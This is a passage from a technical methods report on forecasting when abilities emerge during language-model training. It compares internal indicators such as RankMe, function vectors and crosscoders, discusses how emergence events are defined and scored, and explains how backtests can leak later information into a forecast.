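RankMe needs no labels. It measures how many dimensions a set of activations effectively uses. Billa (2026), in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, a single-author preprint, recorded final-layer activations on 200 examples of a task and stacked them as the rows of a matrix. The singular values of that matrix, $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, say how far the activations extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. RankMe divides each by their sum and takes the exponential of the entropy:

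$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

If a set of activations has singular values of 4, 1 and 1, they sum to 6 and normalize to 0.667, 0.167 and 0.167. The first contributes 0.270 to the entropy and the other two 0.299 each, for a total of 0.868. The effective dimension is $e^{0.868}$, or about 2.38, which is below 3 because the activations use their three dimensions unevenly. Three equal singular values would give exactly 3, and a single nonzero one would give 1. In five small models, with 405,000 to 85 million parameters, Billa found that activations on modular arithmetic problems shrank to about 2.1 effective dimensions early in training, regardless of model size. Billa suggests that the models arrange the remainders around a circle, which needs two dimensions.

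*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) computes RankMe differently, using the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. Squaring the singular values 4, 1 and 1 gives 16, 1 and 1, which normalize to 0.889, 0.056 and 0.056, and RankMe falls to 1.53. Xu applies the squared version to the output of each attention head and calls it the participation ratio, a name that usually refers to another formula, which would give 1.26 here. Because the formulas differ, a threshold from one of these papers can't be applied to values from another.

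Li and colleagues used the last layer's activations on the last token of each text. They report that the curve keeps its three-phase shape (a collapse, an expansion and a slower contraction) when they change the layer, the dataset, or the length or number of texts. This stability does not extend to the curve's values, which an alarm threshold depends on. For example, RankMe can never exceed the number of rows in the matrix. Billa's seven prompt sets for Pythia range from 16 to 200 prompts, so if each prompt supplies one row, the smallest set's RankMe cannot exceed 16 in any model.

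The directions that dominate RankMe may also have little to do with the ability being forecast. When Li and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions from Pythia-1B's activations, its accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, changed only from 0.838 to 0.849. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 0.225, about chance.

RankMe was the fastest of the five geometric measures that Billa compared. On the smallest model it took about 1 second per checkpoint, against 11 for the local learning coefficient, 15 for a measure of how varied the gradients are, 30 for the curvature of the loss and 85 for a related gradient measure called the Fisher effective rank. RankMe still needed only modest compute on real language models, taking about 8 GPU-hours for 308 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, or about a minute and a half each.

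The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, and describes how the loss behaves around a checkpoint's weights. The estimator starts at the checkpoint and takes many small steps that follow the gradient with random noise added, while a penalty pulls the weights back toward the start. It then averages how far the loss rises above its starting value. A small rise means that many nearby settings of the weights work about as well, which counts as a simpler solution in the theory. Billa took 500 steps and discarded the first 100, with a step size of $10^{-5}$ and a penalty strength of 10,000. Repeated estimates on the smallest model varied by less than 5%. The tester must choose all of these settings and the text used to measure the loss. In Billa's multi-task models, the coefficient changed at the same time as the behavior and never before it.

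### Function vectors and the similarity of tasks

A function vector represents a task inside a model. To make one for turning "run" into "running", the tester writes many prompts, each with a few solved examples and one new word. The tester then records the activations at the last token of each prompt, where the model is about to answer, and averages them over the prompts. Averaging largely cancels out the particular words and keeps what the prompts have in common. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, built such vectors for 91 simple and composite tasks in models from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. For most models they averaged the full activations at one layer. For the largest OLMo 2 model they added up the outputs of a few attention heads, chosen for their causal effect on the answers.

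The output is a similarity for each pair of tasks. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. To make predictions, Liu and colleagues scaled the vectors to length 1 and used

$$K(v_i, v_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. They then predicted the accuracy curve of a left-out composite task as a weighted combination of the other tasks' curves, with weights derived from the similarities. The choice of $\sigma$ matters a great deal. They used 0.34 for Pythia-410M and 6.03 for Amber. For two tasks with a cosine similarity of 0.5, $K$ is 0.013 with the first value and 0.986 with the second. In Amber, then, every task counts as very similar to every other one, and the prediction depends on small differences between large numbers.

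Two features of the method make it hard to use as a forecast. Liu and colleagues average only over prompts that the model answers correctly, so a task that the model always fails has no function vector, and there is nothing to compare at a forecast origin where the capability is entirely absent. The prediction for a given training step also uses the other tasks' accuracy at that same step. This can avoid the need to test one more task, but it can't predict accuracy at later steps unless someone first forecasts the other tasks' curves.

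Extracting function vectors involves many choices, which Liu and colleagues made separately for each model. The selected layer ranges from 3 in Pythia-410M to 21 in Amber. For the one model where they selected heads, they report using 15 in one place and 10 in another. One of their three criteria for choosing settings favors layers where a composite task's vector is close to a combination of its components' vectors, which probably helps a method meant to predict composite tasks from related ones. Extracting the vectors takes only forward passes, but the comparison curves require testing each model on all the other tasks at about 20 checkpoints.

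### Features tracked with crosscoders

A probe looks for a property that the tester has named. A crosscoder finds its own features and matches them across checkpoints. It is a small extra network that receives the activations of two or three checkpoints on the same token, $x_c$ for checkpoint $c$. It converts them into one shared list of feature strengths $f_i$, most of them zero, and uses that list to reconstruct each checkpoint's activations. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, a matrix with one column $W_i^c$ per feature. Training minimizes

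$$\sum_c \lVert x_c - \hat{x}_c\rVert^2 + \sum_c\sum_i f_i\,\lVert W_i^c\rVert,$$

where $\hat{x}_c$ is the reconstruction. The first term penalizes errors and the second penalizes the use of many features at once.

The length of $W_i^c$ shows how strongly feature $i$ is present at checkpoint $c$. If the length is 0.2 at the earlier of two checkpoints and 0.6 at the later one, the relative decoder norm is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and the feature belongs mostly to the later checkpoint. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, added a task-based measure. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct answer would change if a feature were set to zero, then divided each estimate by the total across checkpoints, ignoring signs. In Pythia-1B, a feature for plural nouns that describe people, such as "students" and "bloggers", had shares of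 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. These shares don't reflect the size of the effect, so a feature that hardly matters at any checkpoint can still have a share of 0.99 at one of them. For this reason, Bayazit and colleagues looked only at the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint.

Of the indicators here, the crosscoder needs the most preparation. Bayazit and colleagues gave theirs 16,384 features and trained each on 400 million tokens of the model's own training data, about as much text as 190 Pythia steps. Each token has to be run through every checkpoint being compared, and a new set of checkpoints needs a new crosscoder. They used the middle layer and chose the checkpoints by plotting grammar scores and the similarity of activations over the whole run. A forecaster at 1 billion tokens would not have that plot. A crosscoder could be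 trained only on checkpoints before the forecast origin, but Bayazit and colleagues were describing how models learn grammar and did not try this. Work by He and colleagues, who had trouble with dictionaries that start late, suggests that the features would depend on which checkpoints were included.

### What an indicator can name in advance

A forecast has to say which ability is coming, and the indicators differ in where that name comes from.

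| Indicator | What the forecaster must know beforehand | What a change in it can name |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score | That induction heads build on previous-token heads | Induction, unless something else in training rewards these heads |
| Prefix-matching score | The attention pattern of an induction head | Induction, at about the time it arrives |
| Linear probe | A property, with labeled texts | The property has become readable |
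| Function vectors | Related tasks and their accuracy curves | A likely learning curve for a task that the model already sometimes gets right |
| Crosscoder features | Which checkpoints to compare | A concept, after someone reads the texts that activate the feature |
| RankMe | Nothing about any task | The activations are spreading out or contracting |
| Local learning coefficient | Nothing about any task | The solution is becoming more or less complex |

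The previous-token score can indicate a specific ability because induction heads build on previous-token heads. But previous-token heads can also form without induction heads. Howe built an artificial language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even where nothing repeats, and trained ten blocked runs on it. The previous-token head formed in all ten, so the alarm was false every time. Using a mechanism-specific indicator therefore also requires knowing that nothing else in the training data would lead the model to form the same component. To address this, Howe also required an early behavioral sign of copying at the same checkpoint.

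Howe writes that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor, and that finding one takes interpretability research, which a forecasting benchmark can score but not replace. For example, someone forecasting skill at writing exploits or deceiving users has no equivalent of the previous-token head to measure.

General-purpose indicators avoid that problem because they apply to any model, but a change in one doesn't show which skills are forming. If RankMe starts to rise at step 5,000, the model may be forming dozens of skills, or none that anyone tests for. Billa tried to identify the skills by computing RankMe separately on arithmetic prompts, grammar prompts and so on. This links a change to a type of prompt, but a model's activations on arithmetic problems can change for reasons unrelated to solving them correctly. In Billa's small models, early RankMe mostly separated easy tasks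 from hard ones, a distinction already clear from the task definitions.

Xu ranked attention heads by their effective rank summed over training, counting only the part above 1. In six runs of a 51-million-parameter model, a different set of heads learned to retrieve a code word each time, and the ranking identified the right heads in every run without labels. In models with about a billion active parameters, heads in the first two layers that respond to content in general ranked highest, ahead of the induction circuit. Xu concludes that the spectral signal indicates some kind of specialization, and that only a test for a particular attention pattern can identify which kind. A forecaster could use the general signal to shorten the list of heads and then the specific test to identify the ability, but the sum over training would have to stop at the forecast origin.

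### Counting the candidates

Every indicator here has settings, and changing them produces a different indicator. Pythia-410M, the largest Pythia model with ten public runs, has 24 layers, so computing RankMe at each layer with each of Billa's seven prompt sets gives 168 curves. An alarm also needs a threshold, and trying five per curve makes 840 candidate indicators, or 1,680 if the squared version of the formula is also allowed.

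The number of possible indicators grows faster with attention scores. The same model has 384 heads, and Xu's standard screen covers six attention patterns, including attention to the first token and to an earlier copy of the current token. With the five thresholds Xu tried when checking the value of 50, there are 11,520 combinations of head, pattern and threshold, enough for some to match the emergence times of ten runs by chance.

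## Defining the later behavior and scoring the prediction

To check whether an indicator matches the emergence times of ten runs, a tester first needs to set an emergence time for each run. This takes a behavioral test, a pass mark, and a rule for models that pass once and fail later. In one comparison of nine models, the choice of pass mark determined the result.

### Fixed and relative pass marks

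Liu and colleagues asked whether different models learn tasks in the same order. They tested OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia models at about 20 checkpoints each on the 91 tasks used for their function vectors. The tasks range from copying a string to multistep arithmetic. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed a threshold. For each of 36 pairs of models, they computed the rank correlation between the two orders, which is 0 if the orders are unrelated. They repeated this with four thresholds.

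| Pass mark | Mean rank correlation | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.860 | 0.597 | 0.955 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.790 | 0.599 | 0.961 |
| Half of the model's own best accuracy | 0.528 | 0.085 | 0.866 |
| 80% of the model's own best accuracy | 0.500 | 0.077 | 0.773 |

The models broadly agree when the threshold is fixed, but when it is set relative to each model's own best performance, the correlation between Pythia-1.4B and OLMo 2 13B falls from 0.716 to 0.085, which is indistinguishable from zero.

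Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the effect of a relative mark on weak models. If a model never gets more than 4% of a task right, its halfway mark is 2%, which it may reach by luck at an early checkpoint. A better model that climbs steadily to 90% reaches its halfway mark of 45% much later, so the weak model appears to have learned the task first.

The treatment of failures probably widens the gap too. With a fixed mark, a model never learns some tasks, and Liu and colleagues tie those tasks for last place, so two models that fail the same hard tasks agree on them. A relative mark gives nearly every task a learning date, even those the model cannot do. Some of the 0.86 correlation may therefore come from shared failures, and a correlation over only the tasks that both models learn would show how much.

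A relative mark is also a problem for forecasting because a model's best score isn't known until training ends. A model with 30% accuracy at step 20,000 could be halfway to its maximum or already there. Howe twice defined events as reaching half of a run's own maximum, and the rule failed both times because of outliers. The replacement was an absolute criterion that required repetition in the text to improve the model's predictions by at least 2 nats, roughly a sevenfold gain in probability, at two evaluations in a row.

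Under the fixed marks, copying and simple coreference (working out who "she" refers to) emerge first. Changing case, changing word forms and translating follow in that order, and harder reasoning and composite tasks come last. In 54 of 76 comparisons, a composite task such as "translate, then put in capitals" emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 it emerged before one component, and in 3 before both. The 54 include ties, and there may be many because there are so few checkpoints. A forecaster who waits for the components to appear would therefore be wrong in 29% of the comparisons and would get no warning in the ties.

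### Abilities that fade, and stricter tests

The prefix-matching score of Pythia-70M's best induction head fell from 0.93 early in training to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, around step 32,000. Forecasters therefore have to decide whether an ability that appears and then weakens counts as emergence. Baherwani and colleagues count a capability only if the model has it at the final checkpoint. They find when it emerged by binary search, repeatedly testing the middle checkpoint and discarding the half that cannot contain the change. This takes about 8 tests instead of 154, but it works only if a model never loses an ability it has gained. This assumption held when they checked it on their own tasks.

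If the definition requires the ability to last through the end of training, a run that gains the ability and later loses it is recorded as never having gained it. An alarm at step 512 would then count as false even if the ability appeared soon afterward. If the definition instead uses the first success, a lucky answer at one checkpoint can set the date. Requiring two or three passes in a row makes this much less likely, and a later loss can then be treated as a separate event with its own forecast.

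The date assigned to a behavior also depends on how strict the test is. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), which predicts when induction forms in Pythia models, reports that exact copying of a sequence appeared at about 1.27 times the training step at which the attention mechanism behind it formed. The use of earlier context in ordinary text appeared at about the same time as the mechanism. At that ratio, if the mechanism forms at step 5,000, exact copying appears around step 6,350. An alarm at step 4,500 then has a lead time of 500 steps for the use of context and 1,850 steps for exact copying, so a tester can more than triple the lead time by choosing the stricter test, without improving the alarm.

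### Jumps that come from the scoring

Some abilities appear suddenly because of how the test is scored. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability $q$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $q^{10}$, which is 0.1% at $q = 0.5$, 11% at 0.8 and 60% at 0.95. So $q$ can rise steadily while the benchmark score stays near zero for a long time and then jumps. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that averaging over easy and hard questions can also produce an apparent threshold.

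The usual remedy is a continuous score, but it only sometimes works. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, scored 56 models by averaging $-(p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the probability a model gave to the correct option among those offered. A model that raises $p$ from 0.2 to 0.3 improves its score from −0.64 to −0.49, even if it still prefers a wrong answer. This score made progress on a set of Persian questions look smooth, but arithmetic and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, still improved sharply.

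*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a dispute over whether jumps in performance persist under smoother metrics. It also describes a third position, from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). On that account, runs that differ only in their seed fall into two clusters, those that have learned the skill and those that have not, and the clusters remain under continuous metrics. The chance that a run ends up in the successful cluster changes smoothly with scale. If so, a forecaster needs separate forecasts of whether and when the ability will arrive.

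The question format also affects whether an exam shows a sudden emergence or a gradual rise in ability. Testers can have the model choose a letter, or they can compare the probabilities it gives to the full text of each answer. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, note that the second format tracks progress in models of many sizes, while the ability to answer by letter emerges only once a model has several billion parameters.

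A threshold can still be the right target, since a developer may care only about whether the model's code runs. But if the probability of a correct answer rises steadily before the model reaches the threshold, the tester can extrapolate it without looking inside the model. An internal indicator has to predict better than that extrapolation.

Even when a jump is real, someone has to say where it starts. Wu and Lo picked the point by eye and fitted their forecasting method only to models below it. A forecaster without the later models would not have known where to stop. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fitted a curve that is flat at first and then rises in a straight line:

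$$\text{score} = A\cdot\max(E - L,\ 0) + B.$$

Here $L$ is the model's pretraining loss, $B$ is the score from guessing, and $A$ is the slope after the bend. The emergence point $E$ is the loss at which the line bends. The true $E$ comes from a fit to all the models, including the later ones, which is fair for an outcome as long as the forecast uses only the earlier models.

### Scoring five forecasts

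Suppose a capability emerges in five runs that differ only in their seed. In each run, an internal alarm goes off, and a second alarm goes off when the training loss crosses a threshold. Earlier runs suggested that the capability emerges 1,000 steps after the internal alarm and 50 steps after the loss alarm.

| Run | Internal alarm | Event | Lead time | Forecast (alarm + 1,000) | Error | Loss alarm | Lead time |
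|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 4,950 | 50 |
| 2 | 4,300 | 5,300 | 1,000 | 5,300 | 0 | 5,250 | 50 |
| 3 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 900 | 5,700 | 100 | 5,550 | 50 |
| 4 | 5,100 | 6,200 | 1,100 | 6,100 | 100 | 6,150 | 50 |
| 5 | 5,600 | 6,600 | 1,000 | 6,600 | 0 | 6,550 | 50 |

The error is the number of steps between the forecast and the event. The internal alarm's average error is 40 steps and the loss alarm's is zero, so the loss alarm does better on this measure. Both do far better than a forecaster who ignores the runs' internals and predicts each event as the average step of the other four events, with an average error of 660 steps. However, that forecaster could have made the prediction before training began.

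Rank correlation ignores the size of the errors and asks whether the alarms come in the same order as the events. If $d_i$ is the difference between run $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of runs, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Both alarms put all five runs in the right order, so every $d_i$ is zero and both correlations are 1. Swapping two neighboring runs in one alarm's ranking would lower its correlation to 0.9. Five runs can be ordered in 120 ways, so an unrelated indicator has a 1 in 120 chance of a correlation of 1.

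The two alarms differ only in lead time, with a median of 1,000 steps for the internal alarm and 50 for the loss alarm. With a public checkpoint every 1,000 steps, as in Pythia, the loss alarm and the event would first appear at the same checkpoint in all five runs, and the internal alarm would appear one checkpoint earlier. Howe therefore now reports rank correlation and lead time together. Howe's protocol allows one alarm per run. An alarm after the event has no lead time, and a run with an event but no alarm counts as a miss.

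A lower threshold usually brings earlier alarms but more false ones, so lead times are comparable only at similar false-alarm rates. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the capability in which the alarm went off. Howe caps this rate at 5% when choosing thresholds and doesn't count an alarm as false if the run would have acquired the capability with more training.

Some researchers instead set a tolerance band and count the forecasts that fall inside it. *The Kinetics of Training* preregistered a band of 25% on either side, and its forecasts for all six new models fell within it, with a median error of 5%. A band is easier to meet when the events vary less. In the five runs above, predicting each event as the average of the other four would also meet the 25% band every time, with a largest error of 18.5%. The median error of 5% is therefore more informative than the count.

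### Intervals and how often they are right

Split-conformal prediction turns a single predicted step into an interval that indicates how far off the prediction might be. It builds the interval from the forecasting rule's errors on runs that were not used to make the rule.

1. Fix the forecasting rule on one group of runs. Here it is "alarm plus 1,000 steps".
2. Apply it to a second group, the calibration runs, and sort the errors by size. For the five runs above they are 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100.
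3. Choose the coverage $c$, the share of future events that the intervals should contain. With $n$ calibration runs, take the error at position $\lceil (n+1)c \rceil$ in the sorted list, rounding up. For 80% coverage and five runs, that is $6 \times 0.8 = 4.8$, so the fifth error, 100.
4. Add and subtract this error around each new forecast. An alarm at step 5,000 gives an interval from 5,900 to 6,100.

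The method assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that any of the runs could equally well have been the new one. With five calibration runs, the new run's error is equally likely to take any of the six places in the combined ranking, so it is no larger than the largest calibration error at least five times in six (83%). A 90% interval needs at least nine calibration runs, and a 95% interval needs at least 19. With the 15 calibration runs Howe used, the largest error sets the width of a 90% interval, so one unusual run can determine it.

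The tester then checks how many events in new runs fall inside their intervals. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, did this for forecasts of benchmark scores and found that intervals meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%. The tester should report the intervals' width along with their coverage, because an interval that spans the whole run always contains the event. The tester should also report the lead time, because Howe's intervals based on the loss alarm covered the events too, but gave about 50 steps of warning.

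### Testing in time order

With many models released over several years, a random split would let a method learn from models that came after the ones it predicts. Expanding-window testing prevents this. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used it to choose a method for forecasting how well frontier models perform as agents, which carry out multistep tasks with tools. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method on the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it on the first two and tested it on the third, then fitted it on the first three and tested it on the fourth.

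They scored the predictions by root-mean-square error on six benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1. For frontier models, predicting directly from the release date gave an error of 0.125. Using a general ability score, computed from the models' other benchmark results, as an intermediate step lowered the error to 0.082. They refitted the ability score at every stage, using only the models released by then.

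Within a training run, the same scheme uses a rolling origin, which means the tester moves the forecast's starting point forward and refits the rule each time. The later tests reuse most of the earlier data, so the tests are not independent. The length of the test period also limits what the tester can conclude. Pimpale and colleagues used some test windows of only two months, and they acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer horizons.

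### What a few runs can establish

A tester who sees no false alarms in ten blocked runs may be tempted to report a rate of zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If an alarm produces no false alarms in ten negative runs, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 26%, so an alarm that fires on one negative run in four could pass the test. For 33 runs, the total number of blocked runs Howe reports, the limit is 9%. A single false alarm among the 33 would raise it to about 14%. Getting the limit below 5% takes 59 runs with no false alarms, or 93 runs with one. Howe requires at least five negative runs on each side of any split, which avoids the worst failures in fitting a threshold, but five runs with no false alarms still allow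 a true rate of up to 45%.

These limits also assume that future runs resemble the tested ones. Howe's ten clean runs with the previous-token alarm limit its false-alarm rate to 26% only in the artificial language used in those runs. In the other language, the alarm was wrong every time. Pooling such groups into one total hides the difference.

The same caution applies to successes. If intervals contain the event in 15 of 15 new runs, the true coverage could still be as low as 82%. If an alarm comes before the event in all ten runs, it might still miss the event in a quarter of future runs.

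### What an indicator has to beat

The loss is the competing predictor that takes the least compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a "perplexity-capability correspondence", in which models with equal perplexity (a rescaled form of the loss) have the same capabilities, even ones that are hard to know in advance. Snell and colleagues similarly found that models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters with the same pretraining loss performed alike, both before and after extra training on the task. They warn that this may not hold for very different architectures. Losses are comparable only when measured on the same text, so they used a third dataset to compare two series of models trained on different data.

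For a benchmark on which the model already scores above chance, the natural baseline is an extrapolation of its past scores. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network on 144 public training runs to make such extrapolations. The network takes accuracies from the first 20% of a new run, together with the probabilities the model assigns to individual tokens of a validation text, and predicts accuracy over the remaining 80%. Its mean error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points. Standard formulas that convert loss into accuracy had an error of 3.56 points, even though they used the true future loss. The new runs included five sizes of Pythia and a hybrid OLMo model that is not a pure transformer.

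Past scores alone accounted for most of that gain. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the loss formula's error was 3.2 points, compared with 1.57 for a version of the network that saw only past accuracies and 1.41 for the full version. An indicator taken from the activations would have to improve on both network versions. Past scores should help extrapolation much less while a score is still at chance, which is when an internal signal could be most useful.

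Researchers can also forecast scores from smaller models before the large run begins. Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using about 1% of the compute of the two OLMo 2 models they wanted to predict. They predicted the loss on a benchmark's correct answers from model size and amount of training text, then converted that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The average error was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the 13-billion one. On MMLU it was 0.6 and 0.3 points, but on ARC-Challenge it was over 10 for both. The benchmarks whose scores varied most between neighboring checkpoints tended to be the hardest to predict.

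The small models still have to be trained, although this costs much less than training the target. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided training by fitting trends to about 100 public models, and preregistered the fitted trends so that others could check them on future models. Such fits are not always reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases, and that small changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend.

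When a model still lacks an ability, the strongest behavioral alternative to a representation-based forecast is early fine-tuning, or further training a copy of the model on the task. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and found that the ability appeared earlier in pretraining when they used more examples. They fitted this relationship and extrapolated it to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to predict when the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

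A prediction counted as successful if it fell within 0.1 nats of the true emergence point, and all four benchmarks passed. The method also worked with the later checkpoints held back. For MMLU, it succeeded using models trained on 4.3 times less compute than the first model with the ability. The reduction was 3.9 times for grade-school math, and 2.3 and 1.9 times for the other two benchmarks.

A tolerance of 0.1 nats can allow a large error in model size. In a separate forecast for a hard coding benchmark, Snell and colleagues placed emergence 0.15 nats below the loss of LLaMA 2 70B, which they estimated would take a model of about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, 0.1 nats corresponds to a nearly threefold difference in size. Loss falls faster with scale among smaller models, so the tolerance covered a narrower range of sizes in the main tests, but a forecast counted as a success there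 could still be off by a fair amount of compute.

If the forecast is about which ability comes next, a tester can copy the order from an older model. Liu and colleagues' main comparison used a fixed threshold of 80% accuracy and covered the nine models in the four-way test plus Pythia-2.8B, the model with the mislabeled files. The mean rank correlation over the 45 pairs of models was 0.81, with a range from 0.64 to 0.93. As a rough conversion, about four in five pairs of tasks would come in the right order. Choosing a close relative helps. For example, OLMo 3 7B agrees with OLMo 2 7B at 0.93 but with Pythia-410M at only 0.70.

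A forecast can copy the order in which the old model learned its tasks without measuring the new model. An internal indicator therefore gets no credit for predicting that translation will follow capitalization if the old model learned them in that order. The informative tasks are those whose order changes from the old model to the new one. The copied order also doesn't predict when the new model will learn each task, and it is the same for every seed.

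## Keeping later information out of the forecast

A look-ahead leak occurs when information from after the forecast origin reaches the forecast. Leaks are easy to introduce in a backtest because the tester already has every checkpoint on disk. Measurements of the new run can leak this way, but a learning order copied from an older model cannot, because it existed before the new run began. Research on electricity prices has the same problem. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026), a study of British electricity auctions, explains that a live system can read only what others have already published, while a researcher who reconstructs the past from a complete archive may use more recent figures than any trader had.

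Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, turns the requirement into an exact condition, using an idea from computer security. Let $D$ be the full record of a run, $t_0$ the forecast origin, and $F(D, t_0)$ the forecast that the tester's code produces. The code is free of look-ahead if

$$F(D, t_0) = F(D', t_0) \quad \text{whenever } D \text{ and } D' \text{ agree up to } t_0.$$

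So if the origin is step 20,000, the forecast has to come out the same whatever the later checkpoints contain.

### Routes by which the future gets in

Tuning on the final checkpoint is easy to overlook because it leaves only a constant in the code. Suppose a tester trains a probe on each of the 24 layers of the finished Pythia-410M, finds that layer 17 works best, and then uses layer 17 to make a forecast at step 5,000. The choice of layer depends on information that wasn't available at step 5,000. Xu's selectivity threshold of 50 came from the fully trained Pythia-410M, so applying it to that model's early checkpoints also uses later information. A forecaster could fairly use it on a model trained afterward.

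Smoothing across time mixes later results into earlier values. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0 up to the tenth checkpoint and 0.9 from the eleventh on, and the tester smooths the curve using a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of one checkpoint. Each smoothed value takes 40% of its weight from its own checkpoint, 24% from each neighbor, 5% from each checkpoint two steps away, and a little from further out. The smoothed accuracy is 0.05 at the ninth checkpoint and 0.27 at the tenth, although the true accuracy is 0 at both. An alarm set at 0.05 would appear to give two checkpoints of warning before the jump.

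Hewamalage and colleagues list smoothing, and normalizing a series before splitting it into past and future, among the indirect leaks in forecasting. With checkpoints, the most likely version is normalizing by the final score. For example, *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) counts a task as learned when the log-probability of the correct answer passes the midpoint between its initial and final values. Suppose a run starts at −4 and has reached −3.2 at the forecast origin. It has come 27% of the way if it ends at −1 and 80% of the way if it ends at −3, so the scaled value reveals how much improvement is still to come. A tester may use the final value to label the outcome after the run, but not as an input to the forecast. Billa preferred an accuracy threshold for a different reason, because the models usually got only 0% to 15% of the answers right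 at the midpoint.

Dropping tasks that a model never learned also leaks later information into the forecast. Billa's smallest model never reached 50% accuracy on two-digit multiplication in 100,000 steps. Billa excluded this case when calculating how often RankMe dropped before a model learned a hard task, and got 8 out of 8. But RankMe fell early in training for all eight tasks at all six model sizes, so it very probably fell in this case too, which would be a false alarm that the 8 out of 8 rate leaves out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the same bias in tests that ask language models about world events. Testers who keep only the questions that have already been settled are selecting by outcome. The paper recommends keeping only questions for which testers could verify every possible answer by now. For a training run, this means choosing the tasks before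 looking at which ones the model learned.

Grouping tasks by outcome is a milder form of the same leak. Billa classified tasks as easy or hard by when the models typically learned them. RankMe fell within about the first 1,000 steps, and the hard tasks usually took thousands, so this classification makes it almost certain that RankMe will fall before the models learn a hard task. The 100% rate would be stronger evidence if Billa had labeled the tasks from their content alone.

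Lead-lag statistics, which measure how far one series runs ahead of another, often depend on the whole series. Billa dated the RankMe signal to its lowest value in the first 10,000 steps, but at step 400 a forecaster can't know whether the current value will be the lowest. The six models learned 52 of their 54 combinations of hard task, difficulty level and model size, and according to Billa's table they learned 44 of those before step 10,000. For those 44, a forecaster who waited until step 10,000 to find the minimum would have been too late. A live rule could signal sooner, for instance when RankMe has climbed 20% above its lowest value so far, but the lead time would then have to count from the step when the rule triggers, which comes after the minimum. The same objection applies to sliding two curves past each other and reporting the shift at which they correlate best.

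Using shuffled cross-validation on time-ordered data is an old mistake that is easy to repeat with checkpoints. Cross-validation divides the data into parts and tests on each part after fitting on the others. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for researchers, warns that with time series this puts future data into the fit in every round but one. A rule fitted on steps 49,000 and 51,000 only has to interpolate to estimate step 50,000.

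Later information can also leak into a forecast through a related series. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026), a paper on market forecasts, distinguishes direct exposure to later information about the target from indirect exposure to later information about related markets or common conditions. In a training run, using the later accuracy of a similar task is indirect exposure. If the two tasks are close, that accuracy can reveal nearly as much as the target's own.

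### Scrambling the later checkpoints

Fonseca's condition suggests a simple test, which is to run the forecasting code on the real record, then run it again with every checkpoint after the origin replaced by noise or by a checkpoint from a different run. If the two forecasts differ, there is a leak, but matching forecasts don't rule one out. Fonseca planted 33 leaks in a set of data pipelines, and a detector of this kind missed 18 of them. A second common detector, which compares results across different ways of cutting the data into windows, missed all 33. Fonseca's own checker, which analyzes the code without running it, missed none but also rejects some clean pipelines.

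The test is particularly weak at catching decisions that the tester made by hand. If the code contains the line "use layer 17", scrambling the later checkpoints does not change that line, even if the tester chose layer 17 by looking at those checkpoints.

| Leak | Leak-free alternative | Does scrambling expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Layer or threshold tuned on the final checkpoint | Tune on runs that finished earlier, or on checkpoints up to the origin | Only if the code repeats the tuning |
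| Smoothing across time | Average over the current and earlier checkpoints | Yes |
| Normalizing by the final score | Use a fixed scale, or the best score so far | Yes |
| Dropping tasks that the model never learned | Fix the task list at the origin, and count unlearned tasks as negatives | Only if the code repeats the filtering |
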